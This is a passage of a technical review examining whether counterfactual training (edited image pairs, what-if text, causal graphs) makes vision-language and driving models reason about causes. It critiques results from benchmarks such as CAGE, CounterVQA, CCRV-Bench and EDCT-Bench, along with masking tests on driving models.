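The footprint question suggests a direct test of whether counterfactual training teaches causal reasoning. Researchers would train one copy of a model on edited pairs and another on the same number of pairs whose edits don't matter. They would then show both copies ordinary pictures and ask what would happen if something in the scene changed. The questions would have to be about consequences the training captions never mention, in scenes where the usual answer is wrong. If the first copy did clearly better, sensitivity to edits would have carried over to questions about cause and effect.

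*What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) already contains suitable questions about cause and effect. In one example, one of the cats in a picture is on a television screen, so turning the television off would leave one fewer cat visible.

But no published study seems to have run this test on a model before and after training on edited pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not ask CF-VLM what-if questions, and they left visual question answering to future work. Even so, the causal claim is common. *CounterCurate* (2024), which also trains models on altered captions and generated pictures, claims that such examples help models understand cause and effect and predict outcomes in situations they have never seen.

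Sensitivity to edits may not carry over automatically to questions about cause and effect. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), which is about language models, divides answering a counterfactual question into recognising that the premise has changed and inferring what follows. Edited pairs give a model plenty of practice at noticing changes, but they rarely show what follows from one. The evidence below is indirect, because it comes from models that had other kinds of training or from tests that only partly concern causes.

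### Which event caused which?

Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, come closest to a direct test. They gave models a picture and two captions with cause and effect swapped. For a picture of a woman with an umbrella, for example, one caption gave the rain as the cause of the umbrella, and the other gave the umbrella as the cause of the rain. They used 12 linking phrases, such as "is caused by" and "leads to", and took 1,947 pictures from one dataset and 3,511 from another.

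One of the models, NegCLIP, was trained on captions with swapped words. It scored 50.9 percent on the first set and 51.3 percent on the second, while plain CLIP scored 51.6 and 50.4 percent. Guessing gets 50 percent, and people scored over 98 percent. The matching models did well when the false captions changed an object or an activity instead, so they had recognised the woman and the rain.

The training did change NegCLIP's answers. NegCLIP usually beat CLIP on phrases that put the effect first, such as "is caused by", and did worse on phrases that put the cause first, such as "leads to". A preference for captions that begin with the woman would produce this pattern, because that order is right for the first group of phrases and wrong for the second. Seven of the 12 phrases put the effect first, so a model that always chose those captions would score 58.3 percent, and one that never did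 would score 41.7. Two models that write answers, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL, scored 58.1 and 42.0 percent on the first set, so they may have been responding only to word order.

However, this test doesn't require reasoning about the scene, because anyone who knows that umbrellas never cause rain can reject the false caption without the picture. The matching models seem not to understand causal language, which they have had little chance to learn. Weng and colleagues found explicit causal expressions in only 0.08 percent of the captions in LAION-400M, a large web collection, and 0.01 percent of those in COCO.

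They also fine-tuned CLIP on hard negatives that reverse cause and effect. They reported clear improvements on both sets of pictures, although the training data resembled only the first. So edited captions can teach a model to tell causal claims apart when the edits concern causes. But the model may have learned from the words alone which of two events is usually the cause.

### Fluent explanations and explicit chains

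Hoang and Hasan tested models that write answers, using their benchmark, CAGE. Its 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs are divided equally among Pearl's three levels. For questions about interventions and counterfactuals, they compared having the model write only an explanation with having it write a causal chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple", before the explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the explanations and chains from 0 to 10.

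The Abstraction Gap is the proportion by which the chain score falls short of the explanation score:

AG = (T − C) / T

T is the average score for explanations written without a chain, and C is the average score for chains. On counterfactual questions, MiniGPT-4 scored 6.68 for explanations and 2.05 for chains, which gives a gap of 0.69. Averaged over interventions and counterfactuals, the gap was at least 0.50 for seven of the eight models in the main test and 0.03 for the other, LLaVA-NeXT.

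Hoang and Hasan then fine-tuned five of the models on 45,000 questions and answers about 5,000 of the photographs. Two thirds of these examples included a chain. The table shows scores on counterfactual questions about new photographs.

| Model | Explanation, before → after | Chain, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 → 8.08 | 7.61 → 7.28 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7.99 → 8.00 | 4.28 → 6.47 |
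| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 → 7.78 | 2.05 → 0.54 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 4.68 → 7.76 | 1.60 → 3.70 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.06 → 6.06 | 0.75 → 0.82 |

Training reduced Qwen-VL-Chat's gap from 0.46 to 0.19 and increased MiniGPT-4's from 0.69 to 0.93. Hoang and Hasan conclude that fine-tuning can bring out an ability a model already has but can't create one it lacks. LLaVA-CoT fits this conclusion poorly, since its chain score started very low and more than doubled.

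### Is the gap about causes or about format?

Many of the low scores come from models that often didn't write a chain. CogVLM2 followed the requested format in only 1.6 percent of its answers and wrote ordinary prose in 81.3 percent. LLaVA-RLHF left 76.4 percent blank. MiniGPT-4 followed the format in 10.9 percent of cases, and LLaVA-NeXT, the one model with high chain scores, did so in 89 percent. Hoang and Hasan argue that faulty test software would have produced similar numbers of blanks for every model. That is reasonable, but models also differ in how well they follow unusual instructions, regardless of what they understand about causes.

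Replacing the arrows with commas raised MiniGPT-4's gap from 0.70 to 0.99, so the arrows weren't the obstacle. But a list with commas is still a bare sequence, and Hoang and Hasan acknowledge that they can't fully separate weak reasoning from trouble with this kind of output. Asking for the explanation before the chain reduced Qwen-VL-Chat's gap from 0.50 to 0.14, so the model could evidently extract a chain from its own explanation. MiniGPT-4's gap fell only to 0.54, so the order of the answer doesn't fully explain the gap.

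The fine-tuning results are also strange because including chains in the training answers made almost no difference. MiniGPT-4's chain score fell to 0.54 after training on answers with chains and to 0.53 after training on the same answers without them. LLaVA-NeXT's scores were also nearly identical in the two conditions. After 30,000 examples, a model should at least have learned the format, even if it understood nothing about causes. This suggests a problem with the training itself, such as a mismatch between the training prompts and the test prompts.

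Most of the eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do better. Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had none, scoring 8.46 for chains and 8.60 for text.

A model can answer questions like the one about the holiday weekend from general knowledge, so even a good chain would be weak evidence of causal reasoning. CAGE doesn't include a blank-picture condition, and its questions aren't designed so that the usual answer is wrong.

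CAGE also doesn't show that counterfactual training fails, because its training examples are questions and answers about unedited photographs, and none of the models had trained on edited pairs. Hoang and Hasan mention CF-VLM only briefly, saying that methods like it and TripletCLIP improve compositional reasoning but focus on embeddings that help a model discriminate.

Fine-tuning on CAGE left hallucination scores almost unchanged, even when chain scores changed a lot. LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained specifically to reduce hallucination, still had a gap of 0.84. Knowing what is in a picture and writing out its causal structure seem to be fairly separate skills, so CF-VLM's small gains on hallucination benchmarks are weak evidence about its causal reasoning.

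### Training on what-if questions about videos

*Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Its benchmark, CounterVQA, has 3,987 questions about 712 videos of activities such as cooking and basketball. Level 1 questions concern neighbouring events that don't depend on each other, such as whether the person would still have added hot water to the mug without pouring the milk. Level 2 questions follow a chain of events. For example, if nobody had opened the drawer, nobody could have taken out the bowl and put the cucumber in it. Level 3 questions refer to an event that never happened, for example by removing the kneading of dough from a video in which nobody kneads any.

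Their training method, CFGPT, has two stages. First, the model learns to reproduce step-by-step explanations that another model wrote with the help of detailed annotations of each video. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

R = 0.5 · R_causal + 0.5 · R_visual

R_visual measures how well the answer fits the video, and R_causal measures how well it fits a causal graph. Each node in the graph is an event, and each arrow means one event depends on another. Language models built the graphs by proposing, defending and criticising possible arrows, and human checkers rated the graphs 86 percent accurate.

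The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percent.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 60.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.3 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 63.7 |
| Both stages, without the learning from annotated videos | 63.9 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 65.9 |
| Both stages, rewarding only correct answers | 63.4 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| Full CFGPT | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 72.6 |

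The causal graph adds 6.3 points over a reward for correct answers, so information about which events depend on which seems to help. Edited pairs don't usually provide this information.

What the model learned is less clear. The instructions for writing the questions make the answers rather predictable. Level 1 uses events with no causal link, so the answer is "yes, it would still have happened". Level 2 uses events connected by a causal chain, so the answer is "no". At level 3 the answer is usually "yes". Since levels 1 and 3 make up 73 percent of the questions, a model that always answered "yes" would do about as well overall as CFGPT. CFGPT also gets 71.6 percent of level 2 right, so it can't just be answering "yes" every time, but it could have learned to recognise level 3 questions from their wording, which is typically about whether the whole task would still succeed.

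Some of the other scores are suspiciously low. GPT-4o got 6.2 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 8.3 percent on essentially yes-or-no questions. A model that always gave the same answer would do well on at least one level, but neither model exceeded 13 percent on any. The scoring probably rejects many answers for some reason other than a wrong "yes" or "no", so part of CFGPT's gain may come from learning to answer in the expected way.

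An example that Chen and colleagues present as a success also raises doubts. The trained model was asked whether a mechanic would still have adjusted a bicycle wheel without adjusting the chain crank. It answered no, because the adjustment might have been less precise. But that reason implies that the mechanic would still have adjusted the wheel, only less precisely, which contradicts the model's answer.

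CFGPT also barely helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose score rose only from 8.3 to 9.3 percent. The model correctly judged whether an event had happened 98.2 percent of the time, so missing the event doesn't explain its low score. Chen and colleagues report no results on other benchmarks, and the ablations use the full set of questions, so it is unclear how much the training and test videos overlap. Their results show improvement on one type of what-if question, but not that it extends to differently worded questions or other kinds of causes.

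### Separating the scene from plausible wording

*CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using simulated scenes with known causes. In one, a light shines on a pendulum that casts a shadow, and in another, a robot arm interacts with coloured lights. Models had to identify which variables directly affect which others, and then compare two pictures and identify which variable someone had changed first. Spotting a difference isn't enough for this, because moving the light also moves the shadow.

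The table gives accuracy in percent when the prompt contains no examples. The bottom row gives the score for answering "no" to every question about direct effects, or for guessing among four variables.

| Model | Pendulum: what affects what | Robot arm: what affects what | Pendulum: what changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 75.5 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
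| No skill | 66.7 | 58.3 | 25 |

A model can get the first column right from the names of the variables, because it is common knowledge that moving a light moves shadows. Scores are lower for an unfamiliar machine, where general knowledge is less useful. They are lower still when the answer depends on comparing two particular pictures, even though the prompt for that task supplies the causal relationships. We would expect this pattern from models that have learned a lot about causes in general but have trouble applying it to particular images.

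With eight examples in the prompt, Gemini identified the first change in the robot scene 66.1 percent of the time, up from 10.5 percent. With examples, Qwen2.5-VL's score on the pendulum fell to 26.2 percent, but it got better at predicting the outcome of a hypothetical change.

A simulator produced these picture pairs, so the second picture in each pair shows the effects of the change as well as the change itself. The pairs would therefore be good material for counterfactual training too.

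*CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests newer models with 800 questions about 100 real photographs. The questions cover four kinds of task: finding a causal relation, predicting what happens next, diagnosing the cause of a state, and predicting the result of an intervention. Each question also has four harder versions. The first replaces the names of objects with labels such as "Node_A", so the model can't answer from the names alone. The second requires the model to give the coordinates of the relevant object, the third contains a false statement about the picture, and the fourth limits the length of the answer.

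The score gives a third of the credit for identifying the right objects, a third for the right mechanism and a third for the right conclusion. Each part counts only if the ones before it are right. The table shows the average score in percent.

| Model | Original question | Labels for names | Coordinates | False statement | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 97.7 | 65.7 |
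| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 95.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3 | 48.3 | 32.3 | 94.7 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 95.3 | 58.8 |
| Average of 14 models | 77.3 | 54.4 | 41.9 | 90.2 | 54.4 |

The four leading models score almost equally well on the original questions, but the Gemini models lose about 40 points when labels replace names. This is some evidence that they relied on what usually happens to the kinds of objects named, though they might also have had trouble keeping track of which label belonged to which object. Results on the other versions of the questions are harder to interpret. A model can understand why a shelf holds up a vase and still be bad at coordinates, and a very short answer may leave no room to explain the mechanism. Adding a false statement raised scores, perhaps because correcting it directs the model to the right part of the picture.

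The intervention results are the most relevant here. On the original questions, the 14 models averaged 81.8 percent on interventions and 74.3 percent on finding causal relations. On the harder versions, they averaged 59.5 and 61.6 percent. Gao and colleagues take the larger drop for interventions to mean that models recognise causal structure better than they use it. But the two scores on the harder versions are almost equal, and the intervention score drops further because it starts higher. The original intervention questions may just be easier to guess. If a question asks what would happen if someone removed a support, "it would fall" is a good guess whatever the photograph shows.

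### How far does causal training transfer?

The best evidence on transfer comes from a study of text. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on pairs of questions, one about what happened and one about what would have happened otherwise. They also tested it on related causes and effects, because testing only on the cause and effect used in training can't show whether the model is reasoning or remembering examples.

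In one of their puzzles, the happiness of guests at a party depends on how many candies they get and on whether other guests are happy. A model might learn how Anna's happiness affects Dave's, and then have to work out how it affects Cory's. The table covers three problems that are more realistic, about cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school mathematics. It shows the average error rate after training as a percentage of the rate before, with the range across three training methods.

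| Test after training | Errors, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Same cause and effect | 42–53% |
| New cause, same effect | 53–66% |
| Two learned links joined into a chain | 58–69% |
| Same cause, new effect | 117–204% |

Training roughly halved the model's errors on the relationship it covered, and much of that improvement carried over to new causes of the same effect and to chains of learned links. But the model became worse at predicting other effects of the same cause. In the back-yard example, a model trained on how a hit affects the ball might become worse at predicting what the friend does. The finding comes from one small model and a few problems, and larger models may generalise better. Still, it shows that a model can improve greatly on the what-if questions it was trained on while getting worse at closely related ones.

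Edited pairs mostly teach a model how a change affects whether a caption is true, which is further from causal questions than this training was. NegCLIP's results suggest that learning this doesn't by itself produce causal reasoning, at least in an older model that matches images to captions. The gains on causal questions came from training that stated the causes outright, in reversed causal captions, written chains or causal graphs.

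Training on edited pairs could still help indirectly. A model that doesn't detect the fence can't predict that the ball will hit it, so greater sensitivity to edits may remove one source of wrong answers. If the model can already predict how balls move, that might be enough to improve its answers noticeably, even if the training taught it nothing new about causes.

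## Do models trained to explain in counterfactual terms decide by the causes they name?

Some researchers train driving models to write sentences such as "had the car in front not braked, there would have been no crash" and then to choose an action. They call this counterfactual reasoning, but it is quite different from training on edited pairs, because only the text describes an alternative and the video is unchanged. The loss compares the model's words with the words in the training data. It never compares the model's decision on the original video with its decision on a version in which the car in front didn't brake.

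Such an explanation can be right about the crash even if the braking car isn't what made the model decide to stop. The model could have stopped because the scene looked vaguely dangerous, and then filled in a plausible cause.

### The case from driving

In *OmniDrive*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) took nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and simulated manoeuvres that the drivers hadn't made, such as accelerating into a left turn. They used a set of rules to check whether each manoeuvre would make the car hit something, leave the road or run a red light. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers about the consequences. When a model was trained only on recorded paths, the paths it planned collided 3.22 percent of the time and crossed the road's edge 3.90 percent of the time. Adding the questions and answers to the training data lowered these rates to 1.90 and 3.29 percent.

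Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, had a driving model write criticisms of its own plans. The method is unrelated to CF-VLM, despite the similar name. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in images and text and outputs an action, here the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The model first writes a rough plan, such as "keep speed, keep lane". It can then write what would go wrong if the car followed that plan, and correct the plan before outputting a path. Its paths had 17.6 percent less error and 20.5 percent fewer collisions than those of a model that only predicted paths. Compared with a model that wrote plans but no criticisms, it had about 9 percent less error and 13 percent fewer collisions.

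In Pearl's terms, both methods mostly ask about interventions, since the question is what would happen if the car did something next.

### How much of the gain comes from the text?

Peng and colleagues chose training scenes in which a better plan would clearly improve the path. This selection could help even without the criticisms. The table shows the average distance between the planned paths and the human driver's, so lower is better. The model proposes six paths for each scene, and the table gives one score for the best of the six and another for all six.

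| Version | Best of six paths | All six paths |
|---|---|---|
| Writes plans, never criticises them | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same, with extra training on the chosen scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, criticism switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Counterfactual VLA, criticises when it chooses to | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA, forced to criticise every plan | 0.932 | 2.114 |

About two thirds of the improvement in the best path came from extra training on the chosen scenes, without any criticisms. Writing criticisms improved the best path further but made the average path worse. Perhaps the criticisms make the six paths more varied, so one of them is more likely to be good. The average matters too, though, because a car can follow only one path.

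The last row shows that the text can change what the model does. Forcing the model to criticise every plan made its plans, and therefore its paths, much worse. But this doesn't show that the criticisms identify the right things in the scene. A larger model wrote the training examples after seeing the human driver's plan, and it was told to justify that plan without revealing that it had seen it. The explanations it wrote can therefore give sensible reasons for braking that were not the driver's reasons.

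In some other driving models, even the link between the written reasoning and the driving plan seems weak. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning barely affected planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that inserting counterfactual premises into a model's reasoning didn't change its planned path in proportion.

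The gains from OmniDrive may not depend on the what-if questions either, because its training material also includes scene descriptions and general conversation. On DriveLM, a benchmark of questions about driving, this material raised the score from 0.53 to 0.56, but a general-purpose set of image questions raised it to 0.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that training only on paths damages the language model, and many kinds of text might prevent that. Their model also did poorly on the what-if questions. When it predicted a collision, it was right 34.3 percent of the time.

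### The same training with and without what-if text

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, isolated the effect of the what-if text. They trained two versions of each of five models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on dashcam videos of accidents and normal driving. Both versions learned to write whether an accident happens, whether the car with the camera is involved, what the result is and what causes it, and then to choose "stop", "decelerate" or "keep". One version also learned to write a what-if question and answer just before the decision. For example, if a car hit a pedestrian who crossed on red, the question is what would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal, and the answer is that there would have been no collision.

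The what-if text made the models more cautious. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correct "stop" decisions rose by 24.0 percentage points and correct "keep" decisions fell by 14.2 points. A model that outputs "stop" more often would show the same pattern even if it were no better at recognizing when stopping is necessary.

The shift persisted under reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions. With one algorithm, the gap in correct "stop" decisions grew to 31.0 points. The reward gave extra weight to stopping, so Oh and Lee repeated the training without that weighting. The what-if version still got 37.0 percent of the "stop" videos right, compared with 19.3 percent for the version trained without what-if text, but it did worse on "decelerate" and "keep". Given the mix of videos in the test set, the what-if version's overall accuracy was about 43 percent, compared with 46 percent for the other.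 Both scored below the 50 percent that a model would get by always choosing "keep".

In a separate test on videos of normal driving, Qwen wrongly stopped or slowed down in 25 percent of cases after ordinary training and in 69 percent after training with what-if text. This difference is much larger than in the main test, so its size seems to depend heavily on the videos or on how the researchers ran the model.

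One possible cause is that the what-if text for normal videos imagines an accident, so the model writes about a collision just before choosing what to do. But words about danger can't be the whole explanation, because when Oh and Lee inserted text into the videos of normal driving, harmless text led to more unnecessary braking (78.8 percent) than text about hazards (72.3 percent).

### Could OmniDrive's gain come from driving straighter?

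Oh and Lee also trained models on OmniDrive's data with and without counterfactual reasoning. Training with the reasoning made the planned paths straighter. Over 5,119 scenes, the share of paths that moved at least 0.3 metres to one side fell from 8.9 to 3.1 percent. In the 2,286 scenes where the human driver had moved that far, the share fell from 17.9 to 6.0 percent.

This could improve the scores without any better understanding of the scene. Most recorded paths in nuScenes are nearly straight, so a model that almost always goes straight will have a low average error and may have fewer collisions than one that turns at the wrong moment. A planner can easily do well on this benchmark without reasoning about traffic. Ego-MLP, a simple planner that relies on the car's own motion, had a collision rate of only 0.37 percent.

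However, the figures for sideways movement only partly support this explanation. They imply that counterfactual reasoning removed about 270 sideways moves in scenes where the driver also moved sideways, but only about 20 in scenes where the driver went straight. Straighter driving can explain the lower collision rate only if many of those 270 moves were badly timed, too large or in the wrong direction. That is quite possible, since the positions planned by Wang and colleagues' model were off by more than 2 metres on average. Reporting collisions separately for turns and straight stretches would help settle the question.

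### Hiding the cause of the accident

The most direct test of whether the models decide by the causes they name is to hide the cause. In frames from just before a collision, Oh and Lee masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background, and counted how often the model's decision changed. Like the tests with hard positives, this measures selectivity. Hiding the cause should often change the decision, while the other masks should rarely change it.

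People responded this way, changing their decisions most often when Oh and Lee hid the cause and much less often when they hid something else. The table shows how often, in percent, the models changed their decisions before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | What-if text in training | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | No | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
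| InternVL2-1B | Yes | 49.4 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| InternVL2-2B | No | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| InternVL2-2B | Yes | 45.1 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | No | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | Yes | 38.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | 52.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | No | 43.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | Yes | 50.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

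After training with what-if text, Qwen changed its decision about half the time, no matter what Oh and Lee hid. The text made four of the five models less stable but not more selective. Across the five models, hiding the cause changed decisions 1.6 percentage points more often than hiding an irrelevant object after ordinary training, and only 0.4 points more often after training with what-if text. InternVL2-2B responded somewhat more to the cause than to an irrelevant object, but the difference was about the same after both kinds of training.

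Reinforcement learning didn't make the models selective either. With one algorithm, the what-if version of Qwen changed 48.4 percent of its decisions when the cause was missing and 54.8 percent when an irrelevant object was missing.

Oh and Lee also mapped which parts of the image the models' words depended on. When they asked Qwen what the car should do, the overlap between this map and the object that caused the accident was 19.8 percent without counterfactual training and 19.9 percent with it.

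### How much the masking test shows

The main problem is that the decisions vary so much from run to run. Suppose a model gives "stop" a probability of 0.7, "decelerate" 0.2 and "keep" 0.1, and picks at random according to these probabilities. Two runs on the same unmasked video would give different decisions 46 percent of the time. Now suppose that hiding a pedestrian lowers "stop" to 0.6 and raises the others to 0.25 and 0.15. The decision would then differ from the original one 51.5 percent of the time. A 10-point drop in the probability of stopping would therefore raise the rate of differing decisions by only 5.5 points, and a smaller effect could easily be indistinguishable from random variation.

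Running each model twice on the unmasked videos would show how much of the change is noise. Comparing the probability of "stop" before and after masking would be better, because it would also show the direction of the change. The decision change rate counts switches in both directions, but only a switch from "stop" to "keep" makes sense when the pedestrian disappears.

The masks themselves may also disrupt the models, since videos don't normally have missing patches. This wouldn't create a false preference for the cause, because all three conditions use masks, but it could hide a real one. The prompt template also has a slot for a written summary of the scene. If Oh and Lee filled it in from the unmasked video, the models could still have read about the masked object.

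The models are small and bad at the task, and a check of 100 automatically labelled videos found major errors or invented details in the labels for 14. Among the other 86 videos, training with what-if text increased correct "stop" decisions for four of the five models, but stopping was correct in only nine of those videos.

The test is good evidence that what-if text didn't make these models much more selective. It is weaker evidence that they ignore the cause altogether, and it provides little evidence about larger models that drive well.

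### Editing the evidence a model cites

Oh and Lee hid the true cause of each accident, which isn't necessarily the cause the model named. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tests the named evidence directly, through explanation-driven counterfactual testing (EDCT). The researchers ask a model a question about a picture, then ask it to explain its answer. A language model picks out up to two visual details that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes them. After checking that each edit mostly affected the intended area, the researchers ask the original question again.

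In one example, a model answers "rugby" for a picture and cites the oval ball as its reason. After the editor replaces the ball with a round football, the model still answers "rugby" and cites the oval ball.

An edit to the picture doesn't always have to change the answer. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still right, but the new explanation must not mention headlights. A language model therefore judges separately whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture. The overall score counts only cases where both do.

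The benchmark has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. The table shows the results in percent. The first two columns of scores are for the first edit, and the last is the average over all edits.

| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Both fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 61 | 60 |
| GLM-4.6V | 67 | 62 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 55 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65 | 51 | 47 |
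| Pixtral-12B | 58 | 50 | 47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 46 | 44 |

Every model failed at least 40 percent of the time, and the explanations were wrong more often than the answers. The exact scores depend on the judge, and Gemini's fell to 53 or 54 percent when GPT-5.2 chose the details and judged the responses. But the automatic judgments are reasonably reliable. When two people agreed on whether a model had passed, the automatic judgment matched theirs 94 percent of the time.

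A model may fail because it gave a false account of why it answered "rugby", or because it didn't notice that the ball was now round, just as models often fail to notice a bird's third leg. A pass is also ambiguous, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. A model that recognised the car by its shape could still pass by citing the headlights first and then the tyres. The benchmark also makes no matching edits to details the model didn't cite, so it can't show whether the cited details affect the model's answer more than others do.

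None of this tests the effect of training models to explain in counterfactual terms. Ding and colleagues did run a small training experiment, using 48 driving scenes and questions about how many axles a vehicle had. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 69.0 percent of the questions correctly on the original pictures and 34.5 percent on the edited ones. Training seemed to focus its attention more on the axles, but the researchers didn't test whether its explanations had become more faithful.

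### What this means for training on edited images

Oh and Lee suggest that what-if text fails to make models use the cause because the training supervises only the text and doesn't connect it to the visual evidence. A model can learn to write most of this text without identifying the cause, because in their data the what-if answer for an accident is usually that no accident would have happened, and for normal driving it is often that one would have. As with the models that wrote fluent explanations but poor causal chains, the wording can be good even when the model has worked out little.

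Edited images can supply the missing link between the object and the decision. When an editor removes a pedestrian from the road, the right decision changes from "stop" to "keep", so the training supervises that link. The failure of what-if text is therefore not evidence against training on edited images, and may be a reason to prefer it when the aim is to make a decision depend on the right object.

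As with CF-VLM, though, a model could learn to stop whenever it sees no traces of editing, so the training would also need edits that don't change the right decision, such as removing an irrelevant parked car. The masking test could then show whether the training had worked, preferably with realistic edits and repeated runs on the original videos.

Even a model that passed this test might have learned only to associate a pedestrian in the road with "stop". To find out whether it understands why the car should stop, we would have to ask about something the decision labels don't cover, such as whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian at half the speed.
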